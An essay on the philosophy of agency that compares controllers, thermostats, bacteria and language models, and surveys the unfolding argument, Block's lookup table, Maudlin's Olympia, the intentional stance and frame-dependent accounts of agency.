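We can't decide between them by observing more, because all three predict the same commands in every situation. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the planner and the goal hardly makes a description longer, and that some of the simplest descriptions have no meaningful goal at all. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, and that we can't get these assumptions from observations alone.

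An engineer who looks inside the controller can learn more than its behaviour reveals, and could find the part that reverses the commands. But this may not show whether that part is a fault or a setting, because that depends on what the controller is supposed to do.

The corrective controller has the same three descriptions, so the opposite-goal reply doesn't prove that either controller is an agent. It does show that they stand or fall together if information is all that counts. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives the same result. If we treat everything from the challenge to the response as one decision, both controllers score

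0.788 ln(0.788/0.5) + 0.212 ln(0.212/0.5) ≈ 0.18

out of a possible 0.69, just as the mouse that avoided the cheese scored as highly as the one that went to it. The random controller scores zero. Information therefore does distinguish systems that could be pursuing some goal about the challenge from those that could not.

### Accepting simple agents or adding a condition

Counting the inverting controller, the governor and even the Sun as very simple agents keeps the theory simple and testable, and Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably have counted the governor. But our galaxy would then contain at least a hundred billion agents, not counting living things. Calling the Sun an agent also adds nothing to what we can learn about its behaviour from its gravity and fusion. The word "agent" would no longer mark the difference that Biehl noticed between a room with a person in it and an empty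 one.

A control theorist could accept the governor but exclude the Sun by requiring a separate reference value. Changing the governor's gear ratio changes the speed it maintains without altering the engine, whereas the Sun has no obvious setting. The climate is harder to exclude. Over long periods, weathering has to remove carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes release it. If volcanoes released twice as much, the climate would settle at a higher temperature, with the chemistry of weathering unchanged. The rate of volcanic release therefore seems to act as a reference value. We could call it a disturbance instead, but we would have to justify that by saying what the climate is supposed to do.

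Treating agency as a matter of degree makes it easier to accept the Sun as an agent, since it might be one only to a tiny extent, but it requires choosing a scale. Coupling would rank rule 90 above most other rules and give both controllers the same score. MacDermott and colleagues' measure rises with the number of decisions, because they interpret it as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. A thermostat that makes one yes-or-no decision a minute could score up to 998 in a day, while a chess player who makes 40 moves, each from 30 options, could score at most 136. The thermostat may give us more evidence of a goal, but few would conclude that it is more of an agent than the chess player. Dividing by the number of decisions would reverse the ranking, but then a long series of successful decisions would count no more than a single one.

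The remaining option is to add a condition, most easily a norm for what the system should achieve, such as R = W. This separates the two controllers, but whoever set the task supplies the norm. For living things, LuValle and colleagues propose using survival as the norm instead. Their test would resemble Kolchinsky and Wolpert's, but would also check that disrupting the information does no other harm. They have not yet run this test.

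Self-maintenance would supply a norm from within the system, and so distinguish the bacterium that swims towards food from the mutant that starves. But requiring it doesn't easily exclude the Sun, because the Sun's loop helps keep it in existence. When a Sun-like star runs out of hydrogen in its core, the core contracts and heats up until it can burn helium. This looks a little like the switch to another way of maintaining itself that Bickhard requires of a system. A defender of the condition can reply that no part of the star detects the shortage of hydrogen, and that gravity alone causes the contraction. The condition then requires a regulating mechanism that is partly separate from what it regulates, as well as a loop that keeps the system going. Requiring self-maintenance also excludes machines that plan well but don't maintain themselves.

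Requiring a system to adapt its policy when the effects of its actions change would exclude the governor, the Sun, the climate and both controllers, because none of them would adapt in this way. Adaptation can also give evidence of a goal. If an engineer rewired the machine so that "heat" meant "cool", and a controller changed its commands until its responses matched the challenges again, matching them would be the natural candidate for its goal. This still assumes that systems adapt towards their goals and not away from them, but that is a much weaker assumption than specifying the goal in advance. The requirement would probably also exclude a single bacterium, one of the simplest living things that many researchers want to count as agents.

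## Are loops necessary?

Even if the Sun's corrective loop doesn't make it an agent, every agent might still need some kind of loop. An inner loop stays inside the system, as when two groups of neurons keep exciting each other. An outer loop passes through the surroundings, like the one between a thermostat and its room. Each can exist without the other. Inside a proportional thermostat, signals run only from the thermometer to the heater, so its only loop is the outer one. A dreaming brain has many inner loops, but its outer ones are mostly shut down. An argument that agents don't need inner loops may therefore not apply to outer ones.

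### Replacing a loop with a chain

Take a device with one bit of memory, m, which starts at 0. Whenever an input u arrives, either 0 or 1, the device sets

m′ = m XOR u

so after three inputs it holds the XOR of all three. This is an inner loop, because the memory helps to determine its own next value.

A feed-forward circuit can give the same output. Three cells in a row hold the latest three inputs. Each new input enters the first cell, the older ones move along by one, and the oldest drops out. A gate then takes the XOR of the three cells, and no signal ever returns to an earlier cell. If every cell starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the two devices behave as follows:

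| Input | Memory m | Cells, newest first | XOR of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The looped device and the circuit agree for any three inputs. At the fourth, the circuit no longer stores the first input, so it gives the wrong answer whenever that input was 1. Adding a fourth cell would only delay the error by one step, so the circuit needs another cell for every step, whereas the looped device needs one bit of memory however long it runs.

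Larger networks unroll in a similar way. A network of n units running for T steps becomes n(T + 1) units, with one copy of each unit for every moment. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". That would be true of a table listing the response to every possible history of inputs, since each extra bit of input doubles the table's length. Copying the units takes far fewer resources. If updating each of the brain's 86 billion neurons once a millisecond is accurate enough, unrolling 300 milliseconds would take about 26 trillion units, roughly 300 times the number of neurons in the brain.

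Inner loops thus save a lot of space. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that over a limited time they add nothing to what a network can compute, but that they reduce the number of neurons and the energy it needs. Even this saving doesn't always depend on the kind of loop that integrated information, Φ, measures. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feed-forward systems with exactly as many states as the looped systems they replace. A small example shows how this can work. Two bits can cycle through four states in this order:

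00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00

Each bit's next value depends on the other bit, so Φ is above zero. If we relabel the states to follow ordinary binary counting, the order becomes

00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00

The right-hand bit now flips at every step regardless of the left-hand one. Influence between the bits goes in only one direction, and Φ is zero. But each bit still affects its own next value, so the counter has no loops only if a part's effect on itself doesn't count as a loop.

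### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure. Their targets were integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that we become conscious of what we see when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

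1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any system with inner loops, there is a feed-forward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Measurements of brain activity can't be assumed from the start to indicate consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what researchers are trying to find out.

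Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories that say consciousness requires inner loops are either false or outside science. If defenders of such a theory accept that the feed-forward twin could be conscious, they have given up the theory. If they insist that the twin is unconscious, no experiment can support them.

They imagine a surgeon replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the tissue it replaced, so the person still says that the rain sounds like music. According to the criticized theories, the person's experience of sound may have changed or vanished, yet nothing the person says or does would reveal it. The equivalence also works in the other direction. One can raise a feed-forward network's Φ as high as one likes by inserting a device like Aaronson's grid, followed by a network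 that undoes its effect on the signal.

Doerig and colleagues accept that high Φ may be a good sign of consciousness in people. They attribute this to the limited space inside the skull, since brains with loops usually need fewer neurons. They also exempt functionalist theories from their argument. One example is global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A feed-forward network can do this too, by copying the content from layer to layer where other networks can read it.

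### Replies from defenders and critics

Supporters of integrated information theory had accepted the second premise years earlier. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a feed-forward system that matches a highly integrated one over at least four steps, and classes it as an unconscious "zombie". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* extends this to any behaviour, however complex.

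The defenders mainly object to counting only behaviour as evidence. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) argue that this restriction would rule out functionalist theories as well. Functionalists care about which algorithm a system uses, and two systems can behave identically while using different algorithms. For example, a feed-forward global workspace still makes its contents widely available, whereas a table of ready-made answers doesn't. Under the restriction, no experiment can show that this difference matters. Usher and colleagues propose testing theories on humans first, using brain measurements and first-person experience as well as behaviour.

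*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that integrated information theory leaves consciousness with no causal power. If so, we can't trust reports of experience, but the theory's own axioms rest on such reports. This reply goes too far, because a feed-forward implant might produce a report without an experience even if experiences produce reports in ordinary brains, just as a prankster can set off a fire alarm without a fire even though fires also set off alarms.

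Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel turned the argument into a more general dilemma, which Hoel restates in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). A theory predicts a system's experiences from its internal workings, while scientists infer them from its reports and behaviour. If the predictions and inferences can vary independently, one can swap in a system with the same behaviour but different workings. The predictions then change while the inferences stay the same, which falsifies the theory. If they can't vary independently, no experiment could find a mismatch, and the theory is trivial. Hoel applies this to programs too, by replacing a program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs. The dilemma therefore threatens most functionalist theories, including those that Doerig and colleagues exempted.

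Hoel avoids this problem by basing consciousness on continual learning. In a related result, according to Closer to Truth, Vikas O'Reilly-Shah, Alessandro Selvitella and Aaron Schurger, who also co-wrote the original unfolding argument, proved that no fixed feed-forward network can match, over unlimited time, a network that keeps changing its own connections. But the one-bit memory also outlasts any fixed chain of cells, and its connections never change. Over a limited time, one can treat the changing connections as part of the network's state and unroll them with everything else. Hoel also notes that these proofs don't settle whether the changing connections or the loops are responsible for the difference.

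*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the third premise precise by comparing a looped network of four noisy units, with a Φ of 0.28 bits, to a feed-forward chain with a Φ of zero. Someone who sets the input and reads the output two steps later cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording one internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials. Anyone who can record a system's internal units can therefore test whether it has inner loops, but whether the result reveals anything about consciousness is disputed.

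Interventions can also distinguish looped systems from unrolled ones. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that unrolled systems tend to diverge from the originals when someone interferes with them, and presents this as a weakness of unrolling. In the XOR example, though, interference causes more lasting errors in the looped device. Flipping its memory reverses every later output, whereas flipping a cell in the chain causes errors only until that bit drops out.

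### The world still acts back

The argument is less of a problem for theories of agency. A feed-forward twin's behaviour doesn't settle whether it has experiences, but whether a system pursues a goal depends largely on what it does and would do in other circumstances. Someone who holds this view of agency can accept that an agent needs no inner loops.

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes 50 populations of simulated block-catching agents, or animats, that evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen populations reached a perfect score, six with inner loops and seven without. But every animat had an outer loop, because its movements changed what its sensors detected next. Unfolding the animat's network would leave this outer loop in place. Unfolding the outer loop as well would require a fresh copy of the animat's world for every moment.

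Albantakis still denies that the feed-forward animats are autonomous entities, because without inner loops any border around a set of their parts is arbitrary and the animat is only a cascade of switches. Nothing in the animats' behaviour supports this conclusion, so it depends on already accepting that an agent needs its own causal border. The experiments do give some support to treating inner loops as evidence of agency, because the same kind of animat evolved more integrated networks on a harder task that needed more memory.

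Unfolding can also make a controller worse. Suppose an integrating controller's output is 0.1 times the sum of all its past errors. A feed-forward version that stores only the last 1,000 errors matches it for 1,000 steps and then begins to forget. Against a disturbance of d degrees, it eventually settles with an error of

d / (1 + 0.1 × 1,000)

which is about 0.1 degrees if d is 10. The feed-forward version still controls the temperature, though less accurately.

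Self-maintenance theories require inner loops that unfolding cannot replace. The bacterium could in principle record recent food in a chain of chemicals, each turning into the next, and still find food. But its enzymes and membrane also maintain each other. If someone supplied new enzymes and a new membrane for every moment, the inputs and outputs might stay the same, but the cell would no longer be producing itself. The unfolding argument concerns only signal processing, so it is no reason to drop the requirement of self-production.

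### Acting without feedback

Whether outer loops are necessary has to be tested separately. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim, so a goal-directed movement doesn't need feedback while it is under way. But the snake senses its prey before it strikes and finds out afterwards whether it hit, which can affect its next strike. Someone who thinks outer loops are necessary can therefore require them over the snake's life as a whole rather than in each movement.

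In a longer plan, an outer feedback loop keeps small errors from accumulating. Someone who sets off across a dark field 2 degrees off course will miss the target by about 35 centimetres after 10 metres and by 3.5 metres after 100. If they can glimpse the target every 10 metres and aim again, they will end up within about 35 centimetres of it, even if they are 2 degrees off every time. On a short enough walk, or with a good enough aim, they could do without the loop.

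Some actions never give the agent any feedback from their results. A person who signs a will is clearly acting as an agent, but toward a goal that can be achieved only after their death. That person has still had many outer loops in the rest of their life, and it is harder to find an agent that never has any. Imagine a program that receives a map, compares the possible routes, sends the best one to a delivery van, and is then deleted. Its output never affects anything it later senses or does. But it compares the likely results of different actions, as the more demanding definitions of agency require, and the van will arrive if the map is accurate.

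A defender of outer loops might call the program a tool and say the agent is the program together with the people who built it and learned from its failures. But as with the chair and its designers, we learn little about the program from this. The abstract temperature controller of LuValle and colleagues raises the same problem, because it usually succeeds at a task that contains no complete loop. Those who define agency as feedback control can exclude both systems, but they can't use that exclusion as independent evidence for their definition.

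Paralysis breaks the outer loop in a different place. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, holds that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed by the drug curare can sense the world and decide what to do, but can't move. Few people would say that the patient stops being an agent until the drug wears off. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system would do in response to each input as things stand, while a capacity is what it would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having no curare in the blood. The patient has lost the disposition to move but kept the capacity.

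Requiring only the capacity for an outer loop therefore gives the right answer for the patient, but it makes the requirement much weaker. The route-planning program would have an outer loop if someone kept it running and connected it to the van's cameras. Block admits that the distinction is only a sketch and that it is unclear which internal conditions one may add. Without a limit on these conditions, nearly any program has the capacity for an outer loop.

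### A table of answers and an idle machine

Block's paper is better known for a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side gives only sensible replies. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence from it. The machine would pass an hour-long test of conversation, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. The same method could in principle run a robot, since sensors with limited precision can produce only finitely many sequences of readings in a given time.

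Block's machine could never exist. If a speaker could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ replies, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that even in principle no finite table could answer every question in arithmetic, because there are infinitely many. That argument doesn't refute Block, whose machine only has to answer questions that fit into an hour.

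Block's lookup-table machine has a loop, because each reply it gives becomes part of what it looks up next. The robot version also has an outer loop through the world. The example therefore doesn't show that agents can lack loops, even though the table is often treated as the extreme case of a system with nothing going on inside. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that only a theory based purely on behaviour could count it as conscious. If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, it is another case of loops without intelligence. It also shows that a system can match intelligent behaviour without the kind of processing that normally produces it.

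Tim Maudlin's thought experiment concerns loops that exist but never operate. Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness*, published in 1989, argued that a computational theory of consciousness contradicts itself. The argument compares two machines:

1. Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce consciousness, and can handle any input.
2. Olympia goes through the same states as Klara does for one particular input, but by following a fixed script. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, describes the mechanism as a hose that moves along a row of water tanks, filling empty ones and knocking the stoppers out of full ones.
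3. Olympia can't respond to any other input, so she is not running Klara's program.
4. Now attach a copy of Klara at every step, ready to take over if the input differs. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains that this restores the right response to every input.
5. If the expected input arrives, the copies do nothing. On the computational theory, they seem to make the difference between a conscious machine and an unconscious one without taking part in what happens.

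Hardcastle replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations a machine actually performs. Klein (2008) argues that the idle copies aren't needed, because a system can implement a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

A heater illustrates a version of the problem for agency. Suppose we record a thermostat's commands on Monday and play them back to the heater on Tuesday, when the weather is exactly the same. The room stays just as warm, but if someone opened a window, the commands wouldn't change. If we add a thermostat that takes over whenever the temperature differs from Monday's, the whole device controls the temperature, even if the thermostat never has to take over.

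This result is much less strange than Maudlin's. Since control depends on what would happen if something disturbed the room, a spare part can contribute to it, just as a lifeguard makes a pool safer on a day when nobody needs rescuing. The spare thermostat also has to keep checking the temperature, so it isn't completely idle. Agency may require a loop that is ready to operate, even when there are no errors to correct.

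### Language models

Large language models combine several of these cases. To choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word, most of them pass the text so far through a fixed series of layers, and no signal returns to an earlier layer. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Each step is feed-forward, but the model's output becomes part of its later input.

This loop can substitute for an inner one. A model that has to find the XOR of a long series of bits can write down the running result after each bit and read it back at the next step, using the text as the one-bit memory. The loop counts as an inner one only if the text is part of the system. There may also be a loop in the hardware, because a chip may use the same circuits for one layer after another. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that recurrence can mean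 either a feature of an algorithm or a particular causal implementation. A language model can therefore have recurrence in one sense but not the other.

Hoel's 2025 paper argues that language models aren't conscious because a short series of substitutions connects them to lookup tables. One can replace a model with a feed-forward network that has one hidden layer and approximates the model's outputs as closely as one likes, then replace that network with a table. Hoel reasons that no worthwhile theory counts the table as conscious and that the behaviour never changes, so none can count the model as conscious either. This argument relies on the same restriction on evidence as the unfolding argument, so anyone who accepts internal measurements as evidence can reject it. Hoel limits the proof to basic models that don't learn once they are in use. The argument doesn't show that language models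 lack agency, since a robot run by a lookup table would still act on its surroundings.

Outer loops are a more useful test here. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit compares language models with brains that constantly predict what they will sense. When people move a hand, what they see changes at once. A model's output also changes the world, for example when a user posts it online, but Kulveit argues that the loop from the model's actions back to its learning is open or at least very slow.

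A model with tools can run a command on a computer, read the result within seconds, and try something else if the command fails. Its connection strengths usually stay the same until its developers train it again, so learning that lasts beyond the current text takes much longer. If agency requires only an outer loop from action to perception, the model meets that requirement when it uses tools, but not when it answers a single question with a single token. If the loop must also change the policy permanently, the model doesn't qualify while it is in use, and neither does a person who can no longer form lasting memories. That person can still cook a meal or find a way out of a building, which is a good reason not to require lasting change.

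## Does the verdict depend on who describes the system?

Whether a language model has an inner loop depends on whether the text it writes counts as part of the model. Similar choices affect many of the earlier results. Unsupervised Agent Discovery merges interacting controllers or keeps them apart depending on how much leakage the user allows. LuValle and colleagues found that widening a region could reverse the main direction of influence. Some researchers conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a way of describing it.

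### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. In the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals, and assume that it will act rationally on them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

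Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the stance works because it picks out something in the world, so agency is not just a convenient fiction. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, a much shorter description will do. If a random 1% of the dots break the pattern, listing the exceptions takes about 73 more bits. If 25% do, it takes about 730, and at 50% the pattern saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

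Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which people can build a working computer. Suppose a huge arrangement of cells runs a program that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But it takes far less work, and an observer who knew only the rule would miss it. The example is a partial answer to Biehl's question about how to find agents in a universe without labels.

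More than one pattern can be real at once. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a third, Ella. Both usually predict her behavior correctly, but their predictions sometimes differ, and each dismisses their own failures as noise. Dennett holds that if neither has the better record in the long run, no deeper fact determines which of them has found Ella's real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because switching between temperature scales never changes a prediction, whereas switching between Brown's and Jones's interpretations sometimes does.

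Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, in which a short program must be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. This would exclude mappings like Putnam's, which make a rock count as running any program by sorting its states one at a time.

### Agents or devices?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the observer considers both kinds equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

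P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

where each probability on the right is an average over many specific agents or devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals are the four balloons. The possible devices choose each move using only the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the value of −ln P(behaviour) was 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. The path was therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable for an agent, which gives

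P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 940/(940 + 1) ≈ 0.999

An observer who initially thought devices 10,000 times as likely as agents would give the system only a 940/(940 + 10,000), or about 0.09, probability of being an agent. A longer record could overcome that doubt.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents can switch goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. If they can't, the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device. The verdict depends on which assumption the observer makes, but the path is also evidence about which assumption is better. The path is vastly more probable for an agent that can switch goals than for one that can't, so an observer who considered both possibilities would quickly favour the first.

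The definition of a device raises a harder problem. A planner with a goal is also a program that turns inputs into outputs, so if the observer counts every program as a device, one of the devices will be a planner. If the observer penalises programs only for their length, the evidence for an agent can then never exceed a fixed limit set by the length of that planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, this could make everything look like an agent, so they also suggest a penalty for complicated goals. The triangle's path doesn't determine how large these penalties should be.

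*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids. They also discuss some everyday cases informally. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" gives us no reason to expect a curved path, while Newton's laws predict the curve exactly. A thermostat is borderline because the mechanism, "heat the room when it is too cold", and the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple to describe. For the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's internal settings, even though the network only reacts to the current position.

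By the same reasoning, the hurricane is a device, since "it seeks warm water" would poorly predict the paths of storms, which often move over land. The bacterium may be as borderline as the thermostat, because "tumble less when food is increasing" is about as short as "get to the food", and similar descriptions fit the mutant that swims away from food. People who think the bacterium is clearly more of an agent than the thermostat will need a different criterion.

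### Consistent interpretations

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which combinations of goals and beliefs would make a system's behaviour optimal. They prove that every system has at least one such combination and that, if the behaviour is deterministic, some combination makes it the only optimal behaviour. For instance, an observer can always attribute to a system the belief that it will fail for ever if it does anything other than what it actually does. Behaving optimally for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from other things, which casts doubt on the whole idea of testing for agency from behaviour.

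McGregor and colleagues doubt that such empty attributions are ever useful, but they admit that their framework doesn't yet identify the better ones. Orseau and colleagues can exclude many of the empty ones by penalising complicated goals, but the result then depends on the penalty.

Even if an agent's goal is sensible, its behavior can be consistent with different beliefs. Suppose that an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but it can't tell whether it succeeded. For a second attempt to succeed, the agent must choose action A if the first attempt succeeded and action B if it failed. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer could describe the agent as certain that the first attempt failed, or as 90% sure that it succeeded but concerned only with the case in which it failed.

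*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) consider only external behaviour. Also considering internal states narrows the choice of interpretation. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) assign a belief to each internal state of a system. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

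A simple machine takes coin flips as input and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as inferring whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. If it starts with even odds, each head doubles the odds in favor of two-thirds and each tail halves them, so the odds should be 2^d. This interpretation is consistent because the machine adds one to d for each head and subtracts one for each tail. It would be inconsistent if the machine subtracted two for each tail.

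But the two coins' chances of heads could also be three-quarters and one-quarter, which makes the odds 3^d. When d is 2, the machine is 80% confident on the first interpretation and 90% confident on the second. Both interpretations fit its workings equally well. As Virgo and colleagues stress, a system's dynamics can rule out some interpretations without singling out one as correct.

They also found a limit that doesn't depend on the interpreter. A system with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if some inputs make some changes of state impossible. If noise can take the system from any state to any other whatever the input, only trivial interpretations remain. This test is very strict, since many real devices have a tiny chance of almost any error. A test that allowed approximate reasoning would be more realistic.

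*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which actions earn rewards but the solver can't directly see the state of the world. A system can be interpreted as solving one if its beliefs change consistently and it takes the best actions given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the system together with this interpretation an agent. Unlike Dennett, they don't ask whether the interpretation improves anyone's predictions.

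The test concerns only the system's own workings, so the attributed beliefs may be completely wrong. A mistaken agent can still count as an agent, but a system can also pass when the world in which it supposedly earns its rewards exists only in the interpretation. Consistency therefore does not show that a system is steering anything in its actual surroundings.

### Four choices behind a verdict

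Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices made beforehand. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and separate having a goal from adapting behaviour to pursue it. Each of the resulting four properties requires a choice:

| Property | What someone must choose | Example |
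|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The boundary | A stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it |
| Being the source of an action | The causal variables | Kenton and colleagues' algorithms may find an agent with one set of variables but not with another |
| Having a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 °C, and we could call this its goal |
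| Adaptivity | Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

A standard result about inferring rewards from behaviour is that behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goals. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so this reward fits whatever a system does. Excluding it requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

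Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a precise definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, to future work.

The four choices also differ in how well they show that the verdict depends on the description. "Is the person an agent?" and "Are the person and the stick together an agent?" are different questions, so it is no surprise if their answers differ. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of boundary may be special in this way, and say that their conclusion doesn't rest on it alone. But adaptivity may be special in the same way, because changing one's output is different from changing one's rule, and two people who disagree about whether a system adapts may agree once they say which they mean.

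The choice of goal is harder to explain away, because the three rival accounts of what goal, if any, the inverting controller pursues all give it the same boundary, variables and predicted behavior.

### Relative facts can still be objective

If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are objectively correct. Agency could likewise be relative to a frame, with every observer who uses that frame reaching the same verdict. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* takes roughly this position. Its measures depend on the chosen variables and timescale, but it denies that this makes them arbitrary.

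That paper also gives an example of a frame that is wrong. It measures agency partly by "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that a system's choice of actions could transmit to its future surroundings. Suppose a fixed schedule from outside determines what happens. An analyst who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice would credit the system with one bit of empowerment. But the schedule is part of the environment, because the system can't alter it, so the correct value is zero.

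Physicists have a rule for converting velocities between frames, and they know which quantities stay the same. In Newtonian physics, for example, the passenger's velocity relative to the train is 1 metre per second whether we calculate it from the train, the ground or a passing car. Abel and colleagues provide no such conversion rule for agency. They also say it is unclear how to choose an appropriate frame, so we can't yet check what all reasonable frames have in common.

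Some facts probably hold in every frame. A device whose output never changes, whatever its input, is not adaptive whether we look for changes in its outputs or in its rule. People and dogs might count as agents in every frame that predicts their behaviour well, while a thermostat counts in only some. If so, frame-dependence would mainly affect borderline cases, but nobody has shown this.

In their paper on good regulators, Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. Researchers could study together every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal, or they could score these choices against one another. They could also prioritize self-maintenance by treating the states in which a system still exists as its goal. The first approach would show which facts hold under every choice, but it would include all the empty goals. The other two would give narrower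 answers, but researchers would have to justify the score or the priority given to survival.

### Realist replies

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, it becomes a property of a perspective instead of the system. Velocity weakens this objection, because it also depends on a frame of reference, yet a passenger's velocity relative to a train is as real as the train. The objection is stronger if the choice of frame is arbitrary, because then an observer could make any system an agent by choosing the right frame.

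Another reply, from Ohmura and colleagues, is that predicting behaviour from the intentional stance does not explain what causes it. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing one, and attributed beliefs might likewise predict actions without causing them. The researchers also argue that observers who expect different levels of agency, such as pursuing a goal, switching goals or generating new ones, may interpret the same system differently.

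Dennett had already argued that intentional patterns are causal. If a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window, the sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people read English. Changing what the sign means affects the crowd more than changing its colour. Beliefs therefore help predict the results of interventions. Forcing a barometer's needle down, by contrast, won't bring rain, because the reading only correlates with storms. This answers the objection that the intentional stance only finds correlations, but it doesn't show how the brain produces the effect.

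The mechanism matters if two systems can behave identically for different reasons. Baltieri objects that definitions based on prediction can't distinguish real agents from systems that only behave as if they were agents. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. They want to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, which doesn't require deciding whether the thermostat is one. But anyone asking which physical systems are agents still needs to answer Baltieri's objection.

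### The observer is already an agent

If something is an agent only because an observer interprets it as one, we still have to explain what makes the observer an agent. Ohmura and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, another agent has to draw the boundary around that one, and so on. They think this is why Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own boundary.

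Needing an agent to recognise agents doesn't by itself make the definition of agency circular, just as needing living things to study biology doesn't make the definition of life circular. Circularity is a problem only if something is an agent because somebody interprets it as one. Bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone could interpret them, and it would be strange if they became agents only once someone did.

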